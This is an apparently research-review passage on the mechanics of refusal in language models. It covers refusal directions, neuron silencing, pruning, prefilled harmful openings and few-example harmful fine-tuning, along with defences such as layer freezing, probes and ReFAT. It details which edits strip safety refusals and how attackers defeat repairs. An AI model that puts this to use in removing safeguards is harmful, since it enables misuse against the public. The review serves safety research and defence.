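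This does not show that anyone needs to remove several directions to stop a model refusing. In the two-number example, a model could refuse whenever the two numbers add up to more than 12. It would then refuse at the harmful average (7, 9), where the sum is 16, but not at the harmless average (4, 5), where the sum is 9. It would also refuse at the activation (5, 10), where the sum is 15. Deleting the direction (1, 0) turns that activation into (0, 10), and deleting (0, 1) turns it into (5, 0). The sums are then 10 and 5, so either deletion stops the refusal. Deleting any direction between these two also works, so together the directions form a two-dimensional cone. Yet the model follows only one rule, and deleting any one of the directions is enough to stop the refusal.

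If the model instead refused whenever either number was high, deleting one direction could leave the other number to trigger a refusal. Showing that several directions must be deleted requires finding refusals that continue after the best single direction is deleted and stop only when more are deleted.

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that refusal directions at right angles need not be independent, since deleting one early in the model weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions where deleting either one leaves the other's strength unchanged throughout the model. They found several, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In the two-billion-weight Gemma 2, deleting more of these directions at once removed more refusals, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference between the averages.

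This is the strongest evidence for several separate mechanisms, but it comes from one small model. The difference between the averages may not be the best single direction, so beating it does not prove that one direction could never be enough. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same sample answers, which they had produced using the difference between the averages.

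Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and these refusals have directions of their own. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. Some concerned crime or hate speech, and others concerned questions that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or presupposed that it was human. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities between pairs typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2.

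Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. At full strength, every direction made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals differed more than the rate. Some directions produced warnings about illegality, while others produced professional disclaimers or expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, along with other features specific to particular styles and subjects.

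Deletion had less uniform effects. On a pool of test requests covering all 11 kinds, deleting the direction for any one kind undid at most 14% of refusals in Gemma 2 and 39% in Llama 3, and between 1% and 74% in Qwen. But deleting a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 81% in Gemma 2, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. So deleting one direction undid most refusals, even very different ones, provided that the requests used to compute it were varied enough. Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with these figures. Joad and colleagues also report that deleting a safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, yet deleting the same kind of direction undid only 2% of refusals in the pooled Gemma test.

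In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They considered a given number of directions enough if adding them reliably produced refusals, removing them reliably stopped refusals, and including more brought little improvement. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). Different ways of computing that direction gave different results that worked about equally well, as one would expect if refusal had a cone of usable directions but only one had to be removed to stop it.

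Wang and colleagues found, however, that deleting the safety direction did little to stop refusals when they instructed the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Deleting directions computed specifically for general refusals did not work reliably either, even five at a time. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's text became incoherent. The tests used only 50 requests per condition and two fairly small models, but they indicate that a model without its safety direction may keep the ability to refuse when told to, and lose only the habit of refusing harmful requests on its own.

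Some evidence that refusal involves more than one direction rests on a mistake about geometry. A single direction can have any number of non-zero coordinates; the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, has two. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that the direction controlling refusal in an 80-billion-weight Qwen3 reasoning model had its size spread over many coordinates, and it mistakenly takes this spread as a sign that refusal is not concentrated in one direction.

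How an edit removes a direction can matter more than how many it removes. Young compared three edits in ten models: a plain one-direction edit, a refined one-direction edit meant to spare harmless requests, and an edit that deletes four directions. The plain edit left more refusals than the four-direction edit in all ten models, but the refined edit left fewer in seven. Young cautions that his version of the four-direction method may understate what it can do, so the comparison doesn't establish that deleting one direction works better. Still, a poor result with one direction is not enough to conclude that refusal needs several.

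Deleting any one of many directions can stop a model from refusing. This is mainly a problem for defenders, because a model trained to keep refusing after one direction is deleted may still stop refusing when a different one is deleted.

### Reasoning models

A chat model without a chain of thought starts its reply immediately, so it has largely decided whether to refuse by the first word. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first and could decide at any point during it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open models: two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the smaller gpt-oss model.

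They gave each model 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers after each one. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT. If the model's decision to comply or refuse was fixed before it began to reason, the scores should vary as much within a chain as between chains. At the other extreme, if every answer after one chain scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall but 0 within each chain.

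In all four models, the scores varied substantially less once the chain of reasoning was fixed. For gpt-oss, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model would refuse. On requests where the outcome depended heavily on the chain, the first sentence often determined whether one of the DeepSeek imitators would refuse, and two openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

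Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on requests it consistently answered from its average on those it consistently refused. Deleting the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the earlier chat models. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

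In these models, then, refusal does not separate as cleanly from other abilities. The study does not show whether reasoning itself is the cause. A decision to refuse that is spread over many sentences of reasoning may be harder to remove by subtracting one fixed direction, but the unusual ways these models learned to refuse could also explain the result. The two models trained to imitate DeepSeek have no documented safety training of their own and presumably learned to refuse by imitating it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason explicitly about safety rules.

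### Silencing neurons

Researchers can also look for individual neurons that control refusal. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes before adding its result to the activations passed on to the next layer. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons whose values differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and set them to zero.

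Deleting the refusal direction cut refusals on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 34% in Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The eight safety-trained models tested had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Refusals fell by more than half in six of them, but the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 still refused 58% of requests, down from 90%. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the originals on average.

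The drop in refusals overstates how much a wrongdoer gains. Herring and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. When a judge model graded the answers for harmful compliance, scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models, so many of the answers that no longer contained a refusal were apparently not much use. The result also depends on which requests the researchers use to find the neurons. With a different set, refusals in the same Llama 3.1 model fell to 5%.

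The neuron result is compatible with a single refusal direction. Each neuron adds a small contribution to the activations, and together these could move the activations along one direction.

Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base version of each model. The base models also had neurons in similar late layers that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Silencing these neurons had no meaningful effect on refusal, but this is weak evidence on its own because most of the base models hardly refused anything to begin with. Strengthening the neurons was more informative, since it made safety-trained models refuse but not base models. This fits the evidence from OLMo that safety training teaches a model to refuse based on distinctions it had already learned.

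### Newer releases

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. One developer has argued that deleting directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. That developer's newer edit uses optimisation to adjust the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He applied three or four direction-based edits and the optimisation-based edit to every model, with the same nominal amount of automated searching and the same limit on how far the model's answers to harmless requests could drift. He then gave the edited models a separate test set of 972 harmful requests and used a judge model to count the refusals. However, 44 of these requests matched or nearly matched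 ones in the dataset he had used for the search. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's for each pair, in percentage points.

| Pair (older → newer) | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
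| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removal had become harder in some cases but not in others. After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older one. After the optimisation-based edit, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Its two original models refused about equally often, and the newer one refused far more than the older one after direction-based edits but not after the optimisation-based edit. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the claim, because the optimisation-based edit lost more of its effect than the direction-based edits did.

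Some of these differences may be noise. Young ran each edit once on the models in the first four pairs. He repeated every edit on the small Qwen pair, and the share of refusals changed between runs by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point difference after the optimisation-based edit disappeared in the second run. Young estimated the run-to-run variation in two ways, and only the increase for OLMo after direction-based edits clearly exceeded both estimates.

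The choice of test requests also affected the result. The small increase for Gemma after direction-based edits came entirely from a set of 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled. The newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public test sets.

A model that still refuses after these edits does not necessarily have deeper safety training either. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a later step in each layer restores part of the deleted direction. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusals fell further in all four of those models, and by more in the newer model of each pair. A 57-point gap remained between the two OLMo models under the corrected edit, so this design feature cannot explain most of OLMo's resistance. Training on refusals with more varied openings may also make removing a single direction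 less effective, a possibility Young mentions based on an experiment with a small OLMo 2 model.

Some edited versions that other people had published refused much less than Young's own. One version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's edits, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both versions' average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of the original models'. Young's edits therefore came from a limited search, and a more persistent editor could remove most of the refusals they left.

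## Is the reluctance shallow or deep?

Researchers often call safety training "shallow" because small fine-tunes and edits undo so much of it. The word can mean four things. It can mean that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of a model's answers. It can mean that a model's refusals depend on very few of its weights, or on very few dimensions of its activations. It can mean that a model learns to refuse only at the end of training, after it has learned almost everything else. Or it can mean only that refusals are easy to remove, whatever the reason.

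None of these claims implies the others. Refusal could in principle be spread evenly over all of a model's weights and still be lost after fine-tuning on ten examples, and a habit learned on the last day of training could still be hard to undo. The literature often conflates the claims. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls present safety training "fundamentally shallow" and cites as evidence ten-example fine-tunes, changes to an answer's first tokens, a small share of critical neurons and the single refusal direction. Those findings support three different claims, and each needs its own test.

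### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To find out how much such openings matter, they forced two base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers the same way. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests.

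| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models evidently learn in pretraining that a refusal tends to follow an apology. Safety training could therefore produce an almost perfect score on a safety test just by making the model likely to open with an apology, without changing what it would write after a different opening.

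To see whether developers' safety training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p departs from another set q:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)), summed over every possible next token w.

Suppose the only possible tokens are "I" and "Sure". If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 98% and 2% and the base model gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence between the two models is about 1.09. If the safety-trained model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005. Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers to a safety-trained model and its base model, and found a much higher divergence over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

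They then started Llama 2-Chat's answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. With five such tokens, 42.1% of the completed answers were harmful, rising to 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty. The rate flattens well short of 100%. Some of the remaining answers may have been late refusals and others just poor answers, but the overall rate does not separate them.

The way developers train models explains why the effect would stop so early. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

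p(answer) = p(first token) × p(the rest | first token).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making harmful openings rare. Ordinary safety training does little to make a model stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies do not start helping with a fraud and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology is never penalised for what it would have written after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) links this weakness to the way models generate text, with each token continuing the text before it, and suggests that the weakness extends beyond the openings of answers.

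Fine-tuning on harmful examples mostly changes these first tokens too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 such examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the earliest tokens changed most. In a stronger test, they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later tokens much freer to change. Only 4.6% of answers were then harmful, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. For a Gemma model, the figures were 1.9% with the penalty and 81.6% without it. In these two models, the harmful examples increased harmful answers mostly by changing how answers begin. The penalty can't protect open-weight models, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can leave it out.

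This kind of shallowness depends on the training. Qi and colleagues reduced it by training Llama 2-Chat on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. The claim also fits reasoning models less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in gpt-oss the outcome becomes fixed gradually over the chain of reasoning, before the answer begins.

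Models continue to recognize harm beyond the opening of an answer, even where refusal depends on that opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart using a model's activations as the answer grew longer. The difference was clear only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations at that marker. It was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer.

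### Few weights, few dimensions

The refusal direction is the best-known evidence that refusal depends on few dimensions. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for a similar concentration in the weights of two Llama 2-Chat models. They gave every weight w a score

I(w) = |w × ∂L/∂w|, where L = −log p(refusal | request),

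which estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1. They averaged the scores over many harmful requests.

Deleting the highest-scoring weights stopped the refusals but also ruined the model. Its average accuracy on six language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. Many of the weights a model uses to refuse are also needed to write any coherent sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and deleted only those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Deleting less than 3% of the weights this way eliminated nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions, or "ranks", in each weight matrix had a similar effect.

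Three per cent of a seven-billion-weight model is still about 200 million weights, so they are "few" only relative to the model's size. Wei and colleagues also counted lost refusals generously, treating any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

Freezing those weights did little to protect refusals from fine-tuning, which suggests that refusals don't depend on them alone. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, 94% of its answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. Freezing the 67% of weights that mattered most to refusal lowered this only to 89%. With ten examples, freezing helped more, lowering the figure from 53% to 23%. Fine-tuning apparently made the model comply by changing other weights.

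In the same study, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. More than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most accurate heads removed refusals less efficiently than deleting the weights they had found by scoring. Information about harm can therefore be read in many places that contribute little to refusing, which matters for detectors that rely on a model's internals.

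Training also affects how concentrated refusal is within a model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with each of three methods: on example replies, on example replies with reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They measured how much individual parts of each model contributed to refusal. In Llama 3.1, a single attention head had the largest effect after training on plain replies, while a single late block of neurons did after training with reasoning. After preference training, many blocks had small effects.

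More spread-out refusal was not consistently stronger in these two models. In Llama, the version with the most spread-out refusal gave the fewest harmful answers on StrongREJECT (1.2%, against 34.3% after training on plain replies). In Gemma, plain replies and preference pairs both spread refusal fairly evenly over the model's parts, but one version gave harmful answers to 31.0% of the requests and the other to none. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, since the preference training used 11,179 pairs and the other methods used 20,000 examples.

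Some studies trace refusal to particular components of a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, argues that these studies support only the claim that some refusal behaviour is modular, in the models and attacks tested. They do not show that safety training as a whole is a detachable part. Most of these studies measured only refusal, not the rest of a model's reluctance to cause harm.

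### Added late in training

In the OLMo models, refusals appear almost entirely at instruction tuning, after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson looked for a matching change inside Olmo 3 by tracking the refusal direction and a "moral subspace", three directions that separate text with moral content from neutral text. The moral directions had a cosine similarity of 0.869 to their fully trained form after only 1,000 steps of pretraining, and 0.999 by the end of pretraining.

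The refusal direction has no such history. Its closest counterpart in the base model resembled it only weakly and did not develop into it. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, this counterpart stabilized, but its similarity to the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Both directions were nearly the same when recomputed from separate halves of the data, so noisy estimates do not explain the weak similarity.

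Even if the direction is new, post-training might have built it as a switch that takes as input everything the model already represented about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral verdicts. For each pair, he copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other and measured how far the internal signals for refusal and for the moral verdict moved. A value of 1 would mean that copying this part moved the signal as far as copying all the activations.

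| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral verdict | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept changing the moral verdict, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three directions, at about the level that a single direction for harm produced alone (0.33). Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal that a request is harmful, with about three quarters of what drives refusal lying outside the moral subspace. With only 42 pairs, the size of the gap between the two columns is uncertain, and the interval for a related comparison includes zero.

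This would explain why removing refusal from Olmo 3 barely changed its moral judgement. Llama 3.1 behaved differently on both counts. Copying the moral directions moved refusal (0.85) about as much as it moved the moral verdict (0.79), and removing refusal cut the model's accuracy on moral judgement to 0.60. Deleting random directions left that accuracy at about 0.75, so general damage from editing does not explain the drop. Refusal in Llama apparently draws on much of the same content as moral judgement, and an edit aimed at one also harms the other.

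The Olmo result is limited evidence that moral judgement can survive the loss of refusal, because the unedited model refused only a quarter of the test requests and the edit had little refusal to remove. A model that refused more often showed the opposite pattern, but two models are too few to show which pattern is more common. Qwen2.5 fell between the two, and Reblitz-Richardson classed its result as indeterminate.

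Not all models learn to refuse late in training. Orgad and colleagues observed that the base models of the Qwen family already refuse some harmful requests, and infer that they had at least some safety training before release. Results from Nguyen and colleagues support this. On StrongREJECT, the Qwen3 base model gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests, versus 65.5% for the Llama 3.1 base model and 72.1% for Gemma 2. It also declined 17.2% of a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, versus 6.0% for Llama and 0.4% for Gemma.

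A base model can refuse requests without any safety training. Web text collected since late 2022 contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals, and some developers add instruction data to the pretraining mixture. When a base model continues a conversation between a user and an "assistant", it may predict a refusal simply because assistants in its training text often refuse. The model learned to do this during pretraining, but it may only be imitating behavior that other models learned late in their training.

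The fact that a model learns to refuse late in training is not by itself a good explanation for why refusal is fragile. The model learns to answer questions as an assistant at the same stage, and harmful fine-tuning leaves that habit in place. The harmful examples are themselves questions with answers, so they reinforce the habit of answering while training against refusal.

### A hundred examples against six models

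Refusals are clearly easy to remove, but it is less clear what that reveals about where refusal is located in a model, or whether a defender could use that knowledge. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune six safety-trained models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on up to 100 harmful examples. They ran every fine-tune with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on requests from a different source. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a stock refusal phrase, and used a separate judge, Llama Guard, to mark answers as safe or unsafe.

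After fine-tuning on a hundred examples, refusals fell from at least 91% to at most 6% in every model. Lee and colleagues then looked for the layer at which the loss could be reversed. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and, at every token, replaced the output of one chosen layer in the fine-tuned model with the original's. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, doing this at layer 12 restored 0% to 5% of refusals, and doing it at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. The other models showed a similar jump between about halfway and four fifths of the way through their layers. Copying the original model's activations from a harmless request did not work, so the repair needed information about a harmful request.

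Making a fine-tuned model refuse again sometimes required restoring the whole list of activations. In Llama 3.1, restoring only the refusal direction recovered little of the refusal, even though removing that direction can be enough to stop a model from refusing.

The jump suggests freezing every layer up to that point as a defence, so that fine-tuning cannot alter it. In Llama 3.1, where the jump is at layer 15, this meant freezing layers 0 to 17, slightly more than necessary. The table shows the results of repeating the fine-tune with these layers frozen, as ranges over the three seeds.

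| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, fine-tuned | Refusals, fine-tuned with frozen layers | Unsafe answers, fine-tuned | Unsafe answers, fine-tuned with frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92–96% | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
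| Qwen2.5 14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 91–93% | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing layers did not preserve the refusals in any model. The result was the same with full fine-tuning in Llama 3.1, and with freezing a different set of layers, which earlier researchers had recommended, in four other models.

Freezing the layers where the damage usually occurs moved it to later layers. When Lee and colleagues repeated the side-by-side test on the Llama model with layers 0 to 17 frozen, restoring the original activations no longer helped at layers 18, 21 or 24. Refusals came back only when the activations were restored at layer 27 or 28. With layers frozen up to layer 23, refusals came back only at layer 29 or 30. With only layers 0 to 5 frozen, which left the usual site open to change, they still came back at layer 15.

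Refusing requires a series of steps, from reading the request to choosing the first word, and fine-tuning can stop the process at any of them. Knowing which step one fine-tune broke is therefore little help in predicting which others a second could break. Wei and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights led to the same conclusion, though it used a different method to find the important parts.

However, freezing did reduce unsafe answers, most of all in OLMo 2 13B, as the last two columns of the table show. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent. Two thirds included a legal or ethical warning, and a typical one restated the request and added that it was illegal. So some of the models' reluctance survived, but a search for stock refusals would miss it.

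Conversely, three models mostly stopped refusing without becoming much more harmful in a test where Lee and colleagues let the fine-tune change only the top four layers. Refusals fell to 16% or less in five of the six models, but no more than 28% of the answers from Tulu, Qwen2.5 and the smaller OLMo 2 were unsafe. When the fine-tune could change only the bottom four layers, refusals fell to 32% or less in all six models and at least half of the answers were unsafe.

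Freezing worked better against small amounts of harmful data. After five harmful examples, Llama 3.1 with frozen layers still refused 91% to 96% of the requests, while the unprotected model refused at most 5%. After 25 examples, the protection was gone. When harmful examples made up 5% of a training set of 100, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of the time and learned its intended task. When they made up 15%, it refused only 8% to 14% of the time. Lee and colleagues recommend freezing only as a protection against accidental contamination, since a deliberate attacker can choose the proportion of harmful examples.

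They also tried repairing the weights after fine-tuning. The change that a fine-tune makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size, each acting along one direction. After a short fine-tune that altered only the attention weights, deleting the two largest pieces restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models. The damage was concentrated in so few dimensions because of how that fine-tune ran, and other harmful fine-tunes can spread it more widely. In Llama 3.1, the repair restored only 35% of the original refusal rate after longer training, and it failed completely when an attacker deliberately spread the change over more pieces.

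Checking for an unusual pattern of piece sizes would have warned the defender of only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Lee and colleagues set the threshold for this check using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama 3.1, with an intended false positive rate of 5%. Most of the failures the check missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes.

Every attack in the study used the same collection of harmful examples and the same training objective, and none used more than 100 examples. The study mapped in detail where the damage moves in only one model, and tested a single set of frozen layers on each of the others. In those models the point of recovery also moved, but only to between two and nine layers above the frozen ones.

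### What remains after refusal is gone

If fine-tuning stops a model from refusing without erasing its representation of harm, some of its original training might seem to have survived intact. Zhao and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence for this. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that start the assistant's turn. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, the accepted harmful requests grouped with accepted harmless ones instead. Zhao and colleagues take the earlier position to encode harmfulness and the later one to encode refusal. Their slides report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. *HARC* (2026) extends both directions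 to the tokens of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this had "minimal impact" on the harmfulness signal. The evidence doesn't fully support their description of this signal as a model's internal belief about harmfulness. Their strongest test, which made a model answer "Certainly" or "No" to a question about harm, measures something narrower than refusal. In a discussion of the researchers' summary, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The reply conceded that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by producing words that express refusal.

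Lee and colleagues ran a larger test of how well harm recognition survives fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe on each original model to separate 200 harmful from 200 harmless requests, then applied it, unchanged, to the same requests in the fine-tuned model. Six models, four layers and three seeds gave 72 tests. In models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier using only the words in the requests scored 0.834 to 0.846, and the probe scored higher in 67 of the 72 tests.

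Fine-tuning affected the probe's ranking of requests much less than its classification of them. Suppose the probe originally scored two harmful requests 4 and 3 and two harmless ones 1 and 0, and classified anything above 2 as harmful. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful requests score 1 and 0 and the harmless ones −2 and −3. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe now classifies all four requests as harmless, so its accuracy is only 50%. Something similar happened in 49 of the 72 tests, where the probe's accuracy with its original threshold was 60% or lower.

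A defender can reset the probe's threshold using only harmless requests. On Llama 3.1, with requests that neither the probe nor the fine-tune had used, this raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. The reset recovers only part of the probe's lost accuracy, and it does not make the model refuse any more requests.

Interpreting the surviving signal requires a comparison with models that never had safety training. Lee and colleagues trained fresh probes on three base models and on the safety-trained models made from them. The probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the safety-trained ones. Safety training improved the separation slightly at every layer tested, but most of it was already there.

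A high probe score in a fine-tuned model is not evidence that the model has kept anything like values. Probes of the Llama 3.1 base model separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.915, yet the same model gave harmful answers about two thirds of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Any model trained on enough text about crime will represent a request for help with fraud differently from a request for a recipe. To show that more than this distinction survived fine-tuning, researchers would need evidence that the model still uses it when it acts, for example by warning a user or avoiding a harmful step that nobody requested.

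### Changes beyond refusal

The best evidence that safety training reaches deeper comes from the weights that produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues stopped most usable harmful answers by deleting roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the eight billion weights in Llama 3.1, which is 0.001% or less. This took away the model's ability to write what it would otherwise refuse. Wei and colleagues instead took away a model's refusals, by deleting a far larger share of its weights, 3%.

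The deleted weights contributed to many kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues identified weights using only requests about malware, but the same weights also contributed to hate speech and instructions for physical violence. When they tried to delete factual knowledge by the same method, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities, so the method does not find a small, detachable set of weights for everything a model can do.

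To see whether safety training had caused this separation, they deleted more and more weights from base models and from their safety-trained versions. If harmful answers depend on separate weights, the number of harmful answers should fall steeply at first while scores on ordinary tests hold up. If they depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, both should fall together. Safety-trained models showed the steep fall much more clearly than base models. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning without explicit safety training, showed no separation once it no longer refused.

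Olmo 3's checkpoints suggest that preference training changed how the model produces harmful text, after instruction tuning had taught it to refuse. In the checkpoints from pretraining and instruction tuning, deleting the weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more, and the effect largely disappeared when Orgad and colleagues also removed the refusals. From preference training onwards, the effect persisted even without refusals. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded no benefit from preference training.

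This is evidence against the idea that safety training only teaches a model to begin with an apology and leaves the rest of it unchanged, but it is not evidence that the models are robust. The safety-trained models still gave harmful answers when the researchers got around their refusals, and the separation became useful only after someone deleted the weights. Safety-trained models also receive a lot of other training, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot fully separate its effects from those of safety training.

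The model writes far fewer harmful answers after the deletion, so the weights are necessary in that sense. They are not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights cannot write anything. They also do not store the knowledge itself, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, although some of the restored answers looked like instructions but had little usable content.

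## Can it be made to survive later fine-tuning?

Developers can make refusals survive particular kinds of fine-tuning or editing, but nobody has yet shown a method that holds against everything a person with the weights might try. Work on such methods also tests whether reluctance is shallow only because of how developers usually train it. If so, different training should produce refusals that are harder to remove.

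A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can build protections into that training, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. In that case, only changes made before release can help.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

One approach removes the refusal direction during safety training and trains the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. For harmful requests, it minimises

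−p log P(refusal | h − d) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | h),

where h stands for the activations, d for the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and p for how often training subtracts that difference. Training keeps moving the direction, so they recalculated d every four steps. They also trained on ordinary requests with helpful answers, to keep the model useful.

They then removed the direction from the finished models and had three judge models label the answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers after removal.

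| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The models in the middle column were trained on the same data, but the direction was not removed during training. The extra refusals alone achieved almost nothing in Llama but accounted for much of the gain in Gemma. MMLU scores changed by less than a point.

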